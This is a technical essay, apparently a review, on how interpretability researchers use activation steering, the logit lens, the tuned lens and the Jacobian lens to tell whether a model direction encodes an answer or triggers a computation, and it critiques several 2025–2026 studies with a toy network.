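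Raising the score of "To" by a fixed amount can change the output on some prompts and not on others, as can raising the scores of all capitals equally. A process direction would change the scores by different amounts on different prompts.

### Large doses

Steering often uses much larger activations than a model normally produces, as in the swap from antonyms to synonyms in Claude 3.5 Haiku. At such strengths, the model may give the expected answer through a mechanism it doesn't normally use.

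Suppose g never goes above 1 on ordinary inputs in the toy network, and we add a unit that contributes ReLU(g − 2) to the logit for Paris. The unit does nothing on ordinary inputs. If we set g to 4 with France in the input, the logits are 5.5 for Paris and 2.5 for Rome, which looks like the "name the capital" gate working properly. But with Italy in the input, the logits are 4.5 for Paris and 3.5 for Rome, so the network answers "Paris" for Italy as well.

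Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, call this kind of change *pernicious*. They found that several common interventions, including ones that add an average difference, push activations outside their natural distribution. Such a shift can also be harmless. For example, if a later layer multiplies its input by a matrix W and Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh, so adding v to the activation h does not change that layer's output.

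Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that, under standard assumptions, a steered state has zero probability of exactly matching a state that the model could reach from text. Prompts are countable, so they produce only countably many states in a continuous space, and a shifted state will almost surely miss all of them. This is also true of a tiny shift that has no effect on the output, so we can't use the proof to determine which steering doses are misleading.

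Distance from ordinary activations isn't a reliable guide either. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B. Like the extra unit in the toy network, the pathways were inactive on every ordinary test prompt. They changed the models' activations and checked which successful changes depended on the hidden pathways. On a task that required choosing "he" or "she", two standard measures of distance were worse than guessing at identifying the changes that did. Those changes were often closer to ordinary activations than changes that succeeded normally.

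Their alternative is to run the steered model again while limiting the activity of later neurons to its range on ordinary prompts with the same answer. If the steered answer disappears, it depended on unusual activity. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, this test scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when individual neurons left their normal range. When each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, the score fell to 0.39–0.70 in the three larger models.

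When no pathways were planted, at most 0.8% of successful changes in GPT-2 and the Pythia models failed this test. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% failed it on one grammar task, but only with a search method that Liu and Chen kept away from the directions the model normally uses.

A sudden change in output as steering gets stronger can also make a direction look like a gate when it isn't one. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, found that later layers pull altered activations back towards natural ones. Ordinary activations lie in separate regions, or basins, and small changes within a basin tend to shrink. Steering moves an activation from one basin to another, so steering along a content direction could have little effect until the activation crosses a boundary, and then change the answer abruptly.

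When a quantity's values have a known order, steering along a curve can keep the model's activations closer to natural states. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) fitted a curve through Llama 3.1 8B's average activations for each day of the week. Moving along the curve shifted the answer through the days in order. Moving in a straight line made the answer jump between days that weren't adjacent, and sometimes made unrelated words more likely than any day. This control requires a known set of values, which a candidate process direction may not have.

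A simpler precaution is to test several doses, starting within the normal range, and exclude text that has broken down. Khan and colleagues removed outputs that were very short, repeated a token more than 15 times in a row or were very unlikely under the unsteered model. At layer 20, this excluded about 24% of their results.

### Different vectors with the same effect

Even at a reasonable dose, success doesn't show that a vector is the one the model itself uses. For a small dose α, the change in the output is approximately αJv, where the matrix J describes how sensitive the logits are to each part of the state. If Ju = 0, then v and v + u have the same effect:

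αJ(v + u) = αJv + αJu = αJv

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, use this argument to show that many vectors can produce the same behaviour. They also compare vectors from two extraction methods for traits such as formality and sentiment. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two sentiment vectors had a cosine similarity of −0.54 (more than 120 degrees apart), yet the steered texts received similar sentiment scores. This is weaker evidence if neither vector changed the sentiment much. J also varies with the prompt, so two vectors that have the same effect on one set of prompts may have different effects on another.

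One way to test whether a vector's direction matters is to train a replacement that points in a different direction. Sinii and colleagues trained new vectors at layers 14 and 15, constrained to be orthogonal to the originals. Neither matched the original's accuracy, so the direction did matter at those layers.

Sometimes almost any disturbance to a model's activations changes its output. In *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026), vectors for the language of a maths problem gave an average accuracy of 65.87%, while random vectors of the same length gave 62.43%, so the benefit specific to the language vectors is about 3.4 points. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) reports that random vectors pushed some larger Qwen models noticeably towards English. Ward and colleagues found that random noise made the reasoning model write "Wait" more often, though their backtracking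 vector had a much larger effect.

The usual control is to repeat the experiment with random vectors of the same length and report the difference. Vectors from related contrasts are a stricter control. Ward and colleagues tested vectors for deduction and for setting up a problem, and both produced less backtracking than the backtracking vector did.

### One word that causes the rest

A language model generates each word based on the text so far, including its own earlier words. If steering forces only the first word of a long answer, the vector can seem to have triggered a whole process, even though the unsteered model might have continued the same way after that word.

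Sinii and colleagues tested for this by adding "To" to the end of each prompt and running Qwen without steering. Accuracy rose by 10–11 points, about three quarters of the gain from the last-layer vector, so most of what looked like improved reasoning in Qwen came from starting the answer with one particular word. In Llama, adding "Step" worked better than the vector when the model always chose its most likely next token.

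Ward and colleagues checked whether their vector directly promoted "wait" or "but", and found that the base model's version didn't. This rules out a direct effect through the unembedding, but later layers could still convert the vector into a higher score for "Wait". The reasoning model could then backtrack because it had just written that word. Inserting "Wait" at the same points in unsteered text would show how much backtracking the word can produce on its own. Researchers can also block the word while steering, or compare the model's scores before it has generated anything.

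## Projecting a direction onto the vocabulary

Converting a direction into scores for words is a test that takes less compute than steering. Ward and colleagues used it to check whether their backtracking vector promoted "wait". The scores can suggest that a direction encodes an answer or triggers a process, but either inference can be wrong. If the top-scoring words are answers to a task, such as the names of capitals, the direction looks like an answer direction. If they look random, some researchers infer that the direction triggers a process.

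### Activations and directions

The logit lens takes the model's whole activation h at some layer and skips the layers that remain:

scores = W · norm(h)

Here W is the unembedding matrix and norm is the model's final normalisation step, which mainly rescales a vector to a standard length. The result shows what the model would output if it stopped at that layer. To project a direction v, researchers use the same formula with v in place of h:

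scores = W · norm(v)

A direction v has the same top tokens for every prompt, whereas an activation's top tokens can change with the prompt. These tokens indicate v's direct effect, meaning the part of its effect that reaches the output without passing through later layers. Because the normalisation gives v a standard length, the projection shows which tokens v favours but not how much adding v would raise their scores.

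In the toy network, the unembedding reads only p and r. Leaving out the normalisation, which the toy network doesn't have, the projections are:

| Direction | Role | Paris | Rome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| p | answer | 1 | 0 |
| g | process | 0 | 0 |
| F | operand (France) | 0 | 0 |

The projection correctly identifies p as an answer direction for Paris. It is empty for both the gate g and F, which carries the operand. An empty projection therefore rules out an answer direction but does not show that the direction triggers a process.

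In a real model, some tokens always score highest, so a projection never looks empty. Researchers have to judge whether the top tokens belong together.

### Vectors that steer without a readable answer

Nadaf compared steering to the logit lens on 12 tasks, including antonyms, plurals, capitals and the colours of objects. The six models were the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. Each task had eight wordings, each with its own function vector. Nadaf added the vector at various layers and strengths and kept the highest accuracy.

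Nadaf also ran the logit lens on prompts without steering. It counted as finding an answer if the answer's first token was among the top ten. For both steering and the lens, success on a task meant scoring above 10%. Nadaf expected to find tasks where the lens could read the answer but steering failed, and mostly found the opposite:

| | Steering works | Steering fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lens finds the answer | 58 | 3 |
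| Lens doesn't find the answer | 10 | 1 |

The main example is naming capitals in the base version of Llama, where steering reached 88% and the lens 5.6%.

The vectors' own projections also looked random. The vectors for past tense, plurals and English to Spanish steered with more than 90% accuracy, but their top tokens included fragments such as "deo", "aber" and "aday". Depending on the model, an average of 0.3% to 3.5% of the top 50 tokens were correct for at least one item in the task. The exception was the vector for naming the first letter of a word. In base Llama, about 82% of its top tokens were single characters.

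Nadaf concludes that function vectors encode instructions for a computation rather than answers. The projections suggest that these vectors don't work by directly promoting the right words. The comparison between steering and the lens is much weaker evidence.

### Problems with the comparison

In 58 of the 72 cases, steering worked and the lens also found the answer, so the argument depends on ten exceptions. The main comparison for those ten is between a steered model and an unsteered one. Three involve naming a first letter. In the other seven, the unsteered model gave the right answer only 2–9% of the time, so we wouldn't expect the lens to find it often. We also can't use the low readings to determine what the vector contains, because Nadaf took them without the vector in the model.

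Readings from steered runs are more relevant, but for capitals in base Llama they stayed at or below 7.8% through the last layer. Nadaf suggests that the vector redirects attention or opens gates, which the lens cannot detect. That could explain low readings at intermediate layers, but not at the last layer, where the lens uses the same formula that the model uses to produce its next token. If the steered model's next token is "Paris", "Paris" must also be the lens's top token at that layer.

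The mismatch may come from the lenient scoring of steered answers, since the model may have written other words, such as "the city of", before the capital. The lens readings may also have been for the wrong token, since "Paris" with a space in front and "Paris" without one are different tokens. Nadaf used whichever version gave a valid first token, but both versions often do. The readings could also have come from runs with a different steering strength. None of these explanations involves a hidden process. Comparing the last-layer reading with the first token the model generated would help identify the cause.

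The first-letter task has similar problems. The lens test checked for "A" without a leading space, although a model completing "The first letter of apple is" would normally write the letter with one. In base Llama, the lens's accuracy was zero, while the unsteered model got 17% of answers right. The steering scores may also be too high, because an answer counted as correct if the letter appeared anywhere in three generated tokens. Repeating "apple" would apparently count as answering "A". This task produced the largest gap in the study, with steering at 96% and the lens at 4.7% in the instruction-tuned Llama.

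The counts also depend on how Nadaf combined the wordings. The 88% for capitals is from the best of the eight wordings; the average was 66.5%. The paper defines success by the average, but its counts match the results for the best wording. One of the ten exceptions, naming the category a word belongs to in base Llama, averaged only 8.5%. If we use the average for steering, the cases where only steering works fall from 10 to 9, and those where only the lens works rise from 3 to 8. This is somewhat unfair to steering, because the lens figures also seem to come from the best wording. Still, the contrast between 10 and 3 isn't robust.

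Elsewhere in the paper, the number of exceptions is 14 instead of 10. The extra four seem to come from the task of reversing a sentence's sentiment, which has no single correct first word. For the count of 10, Nadaf checked only whether the model's state leaned towards the right sentiment. Guessing would be right about half the time, so the task easily passed the 10% threshold. The count of 14 appears to use the top ten tokens for this task as well.

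Nadaf also states that steering did at least as well as the lens on every task in every model, but the appendix contains exceptions. In base Mistral, for example, the lens found the right Spanish word for every item, while steering reached 92%.

Steering did make some answers readable. In the instruction-tuned Mistral, it raised the lens's score for the colours of objects from 1.2% to 91.8%. Nadaf suggests that function vectors write answers into the state in Mistral but redirect computation in Llama and Gemma. However, the colour task has only about eight possible answers, and the score counts any answer among the lens's top ten tokens. A general push towards colour words could therefore put the right colour in the top ten for every object. Such a push doesn't explain why the score for antonyms in the same model rose by as much as 100 percentage points.

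### Trained decoders and control labels

A model might encode an answer in a form that the unembedding can't decode. Nadaf looked for such answers with two kinds of trained decoder, again using activations from unsteered prompts.

The simpler decoder was a restricted version of the *tuned lens*, which adjusts an activation before applying the unembedding. At each layer, the restricted version multiplied every coordinate of the activation by one number and added another. Nadaf chose these numbers to make the result resemble the final-layer activation. The adjustment closed only 1 of the 14 gaps, raising the first-letter score in the instruction-tuned Llama from 4.7% to 12.8%.

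This decoder can't combine coordinates. Suppose the toy network stored the score for Paris in r and the score for Rome in p, and a later layer swapped them. Rescaling p and r separately wouldn't undo the swap. This restriction makes a negative result weaker evidence, because a more limited decoder will miss more answers, though Nadaf argues that it makes the result stronger.

The second decoder was a *probe*, a small network trained to predict information from another model's activations. Nadaf trained it on 80% of a task's inputs and tested it on the rest. Because a probe can score well by guessing common answers, Nadaf also trained a control probe on the same activations, with the answers randomly reassigned among the inputs. Hewitt and Liang proposed this kind of control in 2019. Nadaf counted an answer as readable if the real probe placed it in the top ten at least 10% of the time and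 beat the control by at least 5 percentage points.

| Model | Task | Logit lens | Probe | Control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama, base | Capital | 5.6% | 39.6% | 12.5% |
| Llama, base | Category | 2.3% | 44.1% | 18.4% |
| Llama, instruction-tuned | First letter | 4.7% | 49.3% | 30.9% |
| Gemma, instruction-tuned | First letter | 8.1% | 91.2% | 34.6% |
| Mistral, instruction-tuned | Capital | 5.6% | 11.8% | 0.7% |
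| Llama, base | First letter | 0% | 33.1% | 30.9% |
| Llama, base | Colour | 2.4% | 82.4% | 88.2% |
| Gemma, instruction-tuned | Colour | 5.9% | 88.2% | 93.4% |
| Mistral, instruction-tuned | Colour | 7.1% | 88.2% | 98.5% |
| Mistral, instruction-tuned | Synonym | 9.1% | 4.9% | 4.2% |

The probe closed the first five gaps and left the last five open. Without the control, the colour results would have looked like a success, with scores above 80%. Nadaf treats these three cases as strong evidence that the answer isn't in the model's state. But a list of ten tokens can hold all eight or so colours, so both probes could score highly without any information about the object, and the test couldn't have detected the right colour even if the state contained it.

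The probe was also at a disadvantage to the logit lens on tasks where each input has its own answer. Few countries share a capital, for example, so the probe's training data rarely included the correct answers to the test questions. On past tenses in base Llama, the probe scored 5.6%, while the logit lens, which needs no training, scored 67.8%. The probe's failure on synonyms in Mistral is therefore weak evidence that the answer is absent.

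A successful probe may be doing some of the computation itself. If the model's state contains the word "apple", the probe could learn to work out the first letter even if the model never did. The control can't reveal this, because its answers are random and so follow no rule that a probe could learn and apply to new words. So even the 91.2% for first letters in Gemma doesn't show whether the probe found the letter in the model's state or worked it out from the word.

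### When the top tokens look random

A direction can project to unrelated tokens because it triggers a process, but also because it carries an operand, like F in the toy network, or an answer that later layers have yet to convert. Some concepts also have no token of their own. The unembedding has one row of weights per token, so a country whose name spans several tokens has no row, and a direction for that country might project to fragments.

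Random-looking tokens can also come from noise, since even a direction that does nothing will have ten top tokens. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate that about 86–94% of a random direction typically has no visible effect on a model's output. Adding such a component to a working vector could change the vector's top tokens without changing what it does.

The result of the projection also depends on the layer. Nadaf's vectors often worked best at early layers, where the logit lens is unreliable for any kind of information. A useful control would project known content directions from the same layers, such as the activation for France minus the average activation for all countries. If these also produced fragments, the fragments from function vectors would not be evidence that those vectors encode a process.

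The measure of correct answers is also narrow, because it counts a token only if it answers one of the 60–95 items in the task. A vector for plurals could have 50 plural nouns as its top tokens and still score zero.

### When the top tokens make sense

Todd and colleagues found that most of their function vectors projected to possible outputs of the task, but Nadaf presents the random-looking projections as a replication of their work. Hendel and colleagues also found meaningful words, although they projected the whole state saved from a prompt with examples.

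| Source | Task | Some of the top tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Todd and colleagues, GPT-J | Plural | cards, stocks, helmets, items, phones |
| Todd and colleagues, GPT-J | Past tense | received, changed, killed, answered |
| Todd and colleagues, GPT-J | Antonym | lesser, counterpart, wrong, negate, destroy |
| Hendel and colleagues, LLaMA 13B | Capital | Paris, capital, cities, administrative, Madrid, London |
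| Hendel and colleagues, LLaMA 13B | Previous letter | e, y, alphabet, preceding, c |

The top tokens for the plural and past-tense vectors are possible outputs. "Negate", "capital" and "preceding" instead describe the operation, and Hendel and colleagues note that such words never appeared in the prompts. The antonym vector has meaningful top tokens, yet it makes GPT-J produce a different word for each input, so meaningful top tokens don't show that a vector is an answer direction.

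Dong and colleagues offer an explanation for the output words. In their simplified linear model, one half of the state holds inputs and the other half holds outputs. Given the examples "France → Paris" and "Japan → Tokyo", with equal weights, the task vector would be

v = ½(France, Paris) + ½(Japan, Tokyo) = (½France + ½Japan, ½Paris + ½Tokyo)

The unembedding uses only the second half, so v projects equally onto Paris and Tokyo. These words appear because v is a blend of the examples, regardless of what it makes the model do when the query is Italy. This may explain the city names in the table, but not words like "administrative", which weren't answers in any example.

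A readable token can also be a removable part of a vector. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) studies a vector that makes Gemma and Llama models write analogies. At high strength, the models often repeated "Imagine" over and over, and part of the vector did point along the unembedding row for that token. If d is that row, the following formula removes the part of v that lies along it:

v_clean = v − ((v · d) / (d · d)) d

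With the rows for all the problem tokens removed this way, the vector still produced analogies, even though "Imagine" appeared 92% less often in Gemma and 75% less often in Llama. So the analogies didn't depend on directly promoting "Imagine".

*From Geometry to Behavior* reports that the vector became 1–5% shorter, which means the removed part was about 14–31% as long as the original vector. The removed part is much larger than the reduction in length because it is at right angles to what remains, so their lengths combine by Pythagoras' theorem. If the cleaned vector is 95% as long as the original, the removed part is √(1 − 0.95²), or about 31%, as long.

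Operand directions can also have meaningful projections. For example, a researcher who looked only at the projection of Arad and colleagues' "primary" feature could easily mistake the feature for an answer direction.

### What a single token's score combines

Even a clear top token can be ambiguous. The word "bug" can mean an insect or a software fault, but it has only one row in the unembedding, so its score combines evidence for both meanings. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Readout Prism*, split such scores into parts. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the rows of the unembedding, which lets them write the row w for a token as

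w = μ + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + e

where μ is the average row, the d's are directions shared by many tokens, the z's are the token's weights on those directions, and e is the remaining error. For a state h after any adjustments by the lens, the token's score is then

h · w = h · μ + z₁(h · d₁) + z₂(h · d₂) + … + h · e

After "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a", the logit lens scored "bug" 20.37 points above "insect" in Qwen3.5-2B. The shared directions accounted for 20.43 points of this difference, and the error accounted for −0.06. The directions that contributed most were related to software faults.

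He and colleagues then tested whether these contributions could identify the intended meaning of 20 ambiguous words in new sentences. Using eight directions for each meaning, they averaged 89.9% accuracy, compared with 40.8% when they chose the directions from randomly labelled examples.

The method also helps when different tokens mean the same thing. On a Chinese prompt about the capital of the UK, a lens fitted to English text gave "London", while one fitted to Chinese text gave the Chinese word for London. Both lenses read the same state, and one shared direction contributed most to both scores. A list containing several languages or spellings may therefore be more coherent than it looks.

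The reconstruction is often only approximate. He and colleagues found that, across six models, it both favoured the right token and estimated the difference in scores to within 50% in about 72–81% of cases. Another training run can also divide the same score among different directions. Like any projection, the method describes only what the unembedding reads. In the toy network, it could split the score that p gives to "Paris" into parts, but it would find nothing in g.

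## Lenses that account for what later layers do

The logit lens finds nothing in the toy network's gate because it skips the layer that reads the gate. Two other lenses replace the skipped layers with a fitted matrix, then apply the unembedding. They can produce words even for directions with no direct effect on the output. For a process direction, though, those words may be the possible results of the process, its name or just the topic of the text.

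### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues introduced the tuned lens in 2023. For each layer, they train a matrix A and a vector b so that the following scores match the model's final scores as closely as possible:

scores = W · norm(Ah + b)

Unlike Nadaf's restricted version, the full tuned lens can combine an activation's coordinates.

The training uses any correlation with the output, even if later layers don't read the information. Suppose the toy network has a sixth number, m, which is 1 when France is in the input and the gate is on, and 0 otherwise. No later layer reads m. The final logit for Paris is always 0.5m, so a lens fitted to predict that logit would rely entirely on m. m would then look like an answer direction for Paris, although changing it has no effect on the output.

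The same reliance on correlation can make the tuned lens give the answer before the model has computed it. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues compared several lenses on a question whose answer was "red", the colour of Mars. The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the way through the model. "Mars" also appeared in some layers, but ranked lower. On this question, a state that contains Mars predicts "red" well, so the lens can give "red" while the model is still computing the operand, Mars. A researcher could then mistake an operand direction for an answer direction.

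In roughly the first third of the layers, the tuned lens predicted the output better than the logit lens almost entirely because of its bias term b, which is the same for every input.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues proposed the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in July 2026. It is based on how an activation affects later output rather than how the two correlate.

Let h be the activation at one layer and token position, and let z be the final-layer state at the same position or a later one. If we change h by a small amount δ, then z changes by approximately Kδ. The matrix K, called the Jacobian, contains the derivative of every coordinate of z with respect to every coordinate of h. Because the later layers are nonlinear, K varies with the prompt. Gurnee and colleagues average it over pairs of positions in 1,000 sequences of text, each 128 tokens long, to get one matrix J per layer:

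J = average of ∂z/∂h

scores = W · norm(Jh)

If J is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens. Otherwise, the top words are those the activation would, on average, make the model more likely to produce now or later.

On a single prompt, K reflects both a direction's general tendency to lead to certain words and its particular effect on that prompt. Averaging K over prompts keeps the general tendency, which helps to identify concepts, but removes much of what defines a process direction, whose effect depends on the prompt.

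Each token also has its own *J-lens vector*. If w is the token's row in the unembedding, a small step d changes its score by w · Kd, ignoring normalisation. The average change is

w · Jd = (Jᵀw) · d

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) explains that, for steps d of a fixed length, the token's score rises most on average when d points along v = Jᵀw, at least for small steps. Researchers can also use these J-lens vectors to read a direction instead of a whole activation. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) ranks tokens by the dot product of the direction with each token's J-lens vector.

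### The toy gate after averaging

Suppose the toy network's input contains France half the time and Italy the other half, and the gate g is equally often 0 or 1. When France is in the input and the gate is already on, a small increase in g raises the logit for Paris by the same amount, so the derivative is 1. In the other three cases, the derivative is 0. The average derivative is therefore 0.25 for Paris and, by the same reasoning, 0.25 for Rome.

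| Direction | Role | Paris | Rome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| p | answer | 1 | 0 |
| F | operand (France) | 0.25 | 0 |
| g | process | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| p + r | general push towards capitals | 1 | 1 |

The J-lens finds more than the logit lens, which gave zeros for F and g. But the J-lens represents the gate as a list of its possible outputs. The gate and the general push produce the same ranking, and normalisation would remove the difference in size between them. So we can't tell from a list of capitals whether a direction triggers the naming of capitals or promotes all of them equally.

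The lens can also be wrong about a particular input. When the input contains France and the gate is off, the lens gives Paris 0.25 and Rome 0, but the network's logits for both are 0.

The gate's effect on each word shrinks as the number of possible outputs grows. With 100 equally common countries, each capital gets an average score of only 0.005, while p still gives Paris a score of 1. In a real model, noise could easily hide such small scores.

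A process direction that changes where an attention head looks may disappear completely. Mohapatra and Bassett's vector, for example, made models answer from fact 2 instead of fact 1. Suppose such a direction moves a small share ε of a head's attention from the first fact to the second. The head's output changes by

ε(value of fact 2 − value of fact 1)

This can change the answer on any one prompt. But if both positions contain the same mix of facts across prompts, the two values have the same average, so the change averages to zero.

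Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, derive a general version of this result. For a direction v of length 1,

length of Jv = a × ρτ × ρc

where a is the average size of the direction's effect, ρτ measures how consistent the effect is across later token positions, and ρc measures how consistent it is across contexts. Both measures of consistency range from 0 to 1. If we count only effects on the logits, ρc is 1 for p, about 0.71 for the gate with two countries and 0.1 for the gate with 100.

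To test the theory, Ostrow and colleagues trained small transformers on an artificial task in which one signal could reverse the meaning of another. As predicted, the J-lens gave less weight to signals whose meaning was reversed more often. However, the transformers' directions for the least consistent signals had more consistent effects than they would in an optimal solution to the task. The J-lens may therefore miss fewer context-dependent directions in trained models than the theory suggests.

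Ostrow and colleagues also suggest building a lens that selects directions with low ρc. It might be better at finding process directions, but it would need a way to exclude directions whose effects are merely erratic.

Researchers disagree about how closely the J-lens resembles a fitted lens. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) shows that if activations followed a normal distribution, J would equal the matrix that best predicts the average future state by least squares. In that case, the J-lens might skip ahead as the tuned lens does. Ostrow and colleagues object that real activations are far from normally distributed, with a few extremely large values. Departures from normality can make the two matrices differ substantially. For example, the toy number m is always 0 or 1, and least squares gives it a weight of 0.5 for Paris, while the Jacobian gives it 0.

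### J-space and the coordinate swap

A vocabulary contains more tokens than an activation has coordinates, so the J-lens vectors can usually be combined in many ways to produce any given activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the *J-space* as the set of activations that are weighted sums of a few J-lens vectors, usually at most 25, with no negative weights. They can then split any activation into the nearest point in the J-space and a remainder. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the J-space part accounted for at most 10% of the variance in activations.

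They also use J-lens vectors to replace one concept with another. For two concepts with vectors v₁ and v₂, they find the amounts c₁ and c₂ that make c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ as close as possible to the activation h. Then they exchange the amounts:

h_new = h + (c₂ − c₁)v₁ + (c₁ − c₂)v₂

The test on capitals, languages and continents used a *coordinate swap* to replace France with China. The swap exchanges the amounts of the France and China vectors in an activation, so 3 units of France and 0.5 of China become 0.5 of France and 3 of China. Everything at right angles to the two vectors stays the same.

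The activation determines how large a standard swap is, so researchers don't have to choose the size themselves. But if neither concept is present, the swap changes almost nothing, so its failure doesn't rule out that the model uses the concept.

Since a J-lens vector raises the score of a word on average, it might just be an answer direction. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues added the vector for "lightning" throughout a user's message and told the model that someone might have planted a thought in its activations. The model named lightning when it reported the thought, but the vector didn't make it say the word earlier in its reply. In this case, the vector carried content the model could report, without pushing the model to say the word at every opportunity.

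### How much of a concept is in the J-space

To measure how much of a concept the J-lens captures, Gurnee and colleagues first derived a vector for the concept by another method. They recorded Claude Sonnet 4.5's state just before it answered "Tell me about" followed by the concept, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then approximated this vector with 16 J-lens vectors. The approximation, called the J-space part, typically contained only 6–7% of the vector's variance. Variance depends on squared length, so this part was still about a quarter as long as the whole vector (√0.065 ≈ 0.25).

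Next, they told the model to think of an item from a category, such as sports, and then name it. Before it answered, they swapped the item for another, using different parts of the concept vectors. They scaled all the changes to the same size.

| Vectors used for the swap | New item among the model's top five words |
| --- | --- |
| J-lens vectors | 88% |
| J-space part of the concept vectors | 59% |
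| Remainder | 5% |

A small part of a concept vector produced most of the vector's effect on what the model reported. This is partly expected, because J-lens vectors are the directions that best promote words and the task was to say a word. The scaling also enlarged the J-space part relative to the remainder.

A second experiment is more informative because the model never had to say the concept. Gurnee and colleagues used 90 questions with an unspoken intermediate step, such as identifying a country before answering a question about it. Swapping the J-space part of the intermediate concept produced the answer for the new concept 61% of the time, about the same as swapping J-lens vectors. Swapping the remainder worked 28% of the time, but only 6% when they also held the concept's J-space amounts at their original values. This suggests that the remainder affected the answer mostly by changing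 the J-space part in later layers.

### Content that a process doesn't use

A concept can be readable and affect some answers while having no role in the task at hand. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude different tasks involving passages in a language they didn't name, such as Spanish. They then swapped the J-lens vectors for Spanish and French.

| Task | Without the swap | With the swap |
| --- | --- | --- |
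| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |
| Detect a French sentence in the passage | Yes | Yes |

Across eight passages, the swap changed nearly all the answers that involved reporting the language or reasoning about it, but had little effect on continuing the passage or detecting a change of language. Yet the language's name appeared in the J-lens about equally often in all these tasks. The swap therefore indicates that the "Spanish" direction does not control which language the model writes in, even though "Spanish" appears in the readout while the model writes Spanish.

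Gurnee and colleagues made the swap at the question's tokens, so the model may still have taken the language from its states on the passage. An experiment on line lengths makes it less likely that this explains everything. When Claude continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right place, although no numbers appeared in the J-lens. Swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties at every position didn't move the line breaks.

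When the model was asked how many characters a line contained, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65. When it was asked for the first letter of the count, the swap changed its answer from "F" to "S". So the model can use the same information in different forms for different tasks, and the J-lens reads only some of those forms.

Gurnee and colleagues call computations that don't depend on the J-space *automatic*. They removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at each token, except those for words the model was about to output. When they did this across a wide range of layers, the model's accuracy fell almost to zero on two-step questions but barely changed on sentiment judgments and multiple-choice questions. They can't yet predict which computations will need the J-space, so a process direction's absence from the readout is weak evidence that the process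 isn't running.

### Words that name an operation

Sometimes the J-lens gives a word for an operation instead of an operand or an answer. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 copied an unrelated sentence while following an instruction to work out 3² − 2. At one token of the copied sentence, the J-lens gave "arithmetic" and "math", and in later layers it gave "nine" and then "seven".

When a lens returns "arithmetic" for a direction, that direction might trigger the calculation, or it might just describe the topic of the instruction. For example, in the version of the toy network where g is also the logit for "capital", the J-lens gives g a score of 1 for "capital" and 0.25 each for "Paris" and "Rome". If we disconnect g from the later layer, g no longer makes the network name any capitals, but its score for "capital" stays at 1 because that score comes from g's direct connection to the output.

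"Arithmetic" is also too general to specify the calculation. For example, 3² + 2 is also arithmetic, but its answer is 11. At most, the direction could start a calculation, with other directions determining which one.

To test whether the "arithmetic" direction triggers the calculation, we could remove it and check whether "nine" and "seven" disappear while the original numbers remain available. We could also add it to prompts that contain numbers but don't ask for a calculation. If it triggers one, results should appear and change with the numbers. Finally, we could look at text that discusses arithmetic without requiring any. If the direction is just as strong there but no results appear, it doesn't trigger the calculation by itself.

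Swapping one operation for another is stronger evidence, but only if the inputs vary. Gurnee and colleagues showed Claude a series of choices between A and B, ending in A, and told it that the latest outcome had made it happy or sad. Claude then had to consider whether to repeat or switch. The J-lens gave words such as "repeat" after a happy outcome and "switch" after a sad one, and swapping these directions reversed the choice. But because the last choice was A, switching always meant choosing B, so a direction that promoted "B" would have had the same effect. If the last choice had been B, a direction for switching should have produced A.

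The clearest example is the calculation (4 + 17) * 2 + 7. The J-lens gave "doubled" as well as the intermediate results, and replacing "doubled" with "tripled" changed the answer from 49 to 70, which is 21 × 3 + 7. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model had combined "multiply" and "2" into a single doubling operation.

But the swap might instead have replaced the operand 2 with 3. We could distinguish these explanations by making the same swap in (4 + 17) + 2 + 7. If the directions stand for the numbers 2 and 3, the answer should change from 30 to 31. If they stand for doubling and tripling, the swap should have little effect, because nothing in the sum is doubled. Repeating the original swap with other starting numbers would also show whether the model triples whatever number it has reached.

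In the same sum, replacing 42 with 63 made the model favour 70 (63 + 7), while replacing 21 with 63 made it favour 133 (63 × 2 + 7). So 63 acted as an operand, and its effect depended on which calculation came next.

### Finding variables and finding algorithms

Anthropic invited an outside review of the J-lens. The review distinguishes methods that find variables from methods that find algorithms. A variable is a piece of information that the model stores, such as "spider", and an algorithm is the way the model computes one variable from others. The review places the J-lens firmly among the methods for finding variables and describes it as more useful for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them.

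However, a model may have variables that represent the algorithm it is about to run. The review reports a possible example in Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model whose vocabulary has single tokens for some whole Chinese phrases. On ambiguous text, such as a line of verse without context, the J-lens gave phrases meaning "what does it mean" and "this sentence", followed by words like "poem" or "song". Steering against these phrases made the model worse at working out what kind of text it had been given. The phrases may represent a process for resolving ambiguity, but they may also just indicate that the text is ambiguous. The steering could also have harmed the model's performance more generally.

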